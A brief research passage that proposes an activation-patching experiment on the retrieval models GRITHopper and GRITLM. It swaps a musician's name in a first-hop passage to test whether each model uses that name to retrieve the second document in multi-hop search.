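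The two-hop experiment could be adapted to GRITHopper and GRITLM, which nearly tied at the first hop on MultiHop-RAG and encode a question together with the passages found so far. One could replace Andrew Wood's name in the first passage with another musician's and copy only the states at the name from that run into the original run. If the next search then returns a passage about the other musician, the model uses the name to find its second document. If this happens in only one model, the two use the first passage differently, even if a probe can decode the name from both.
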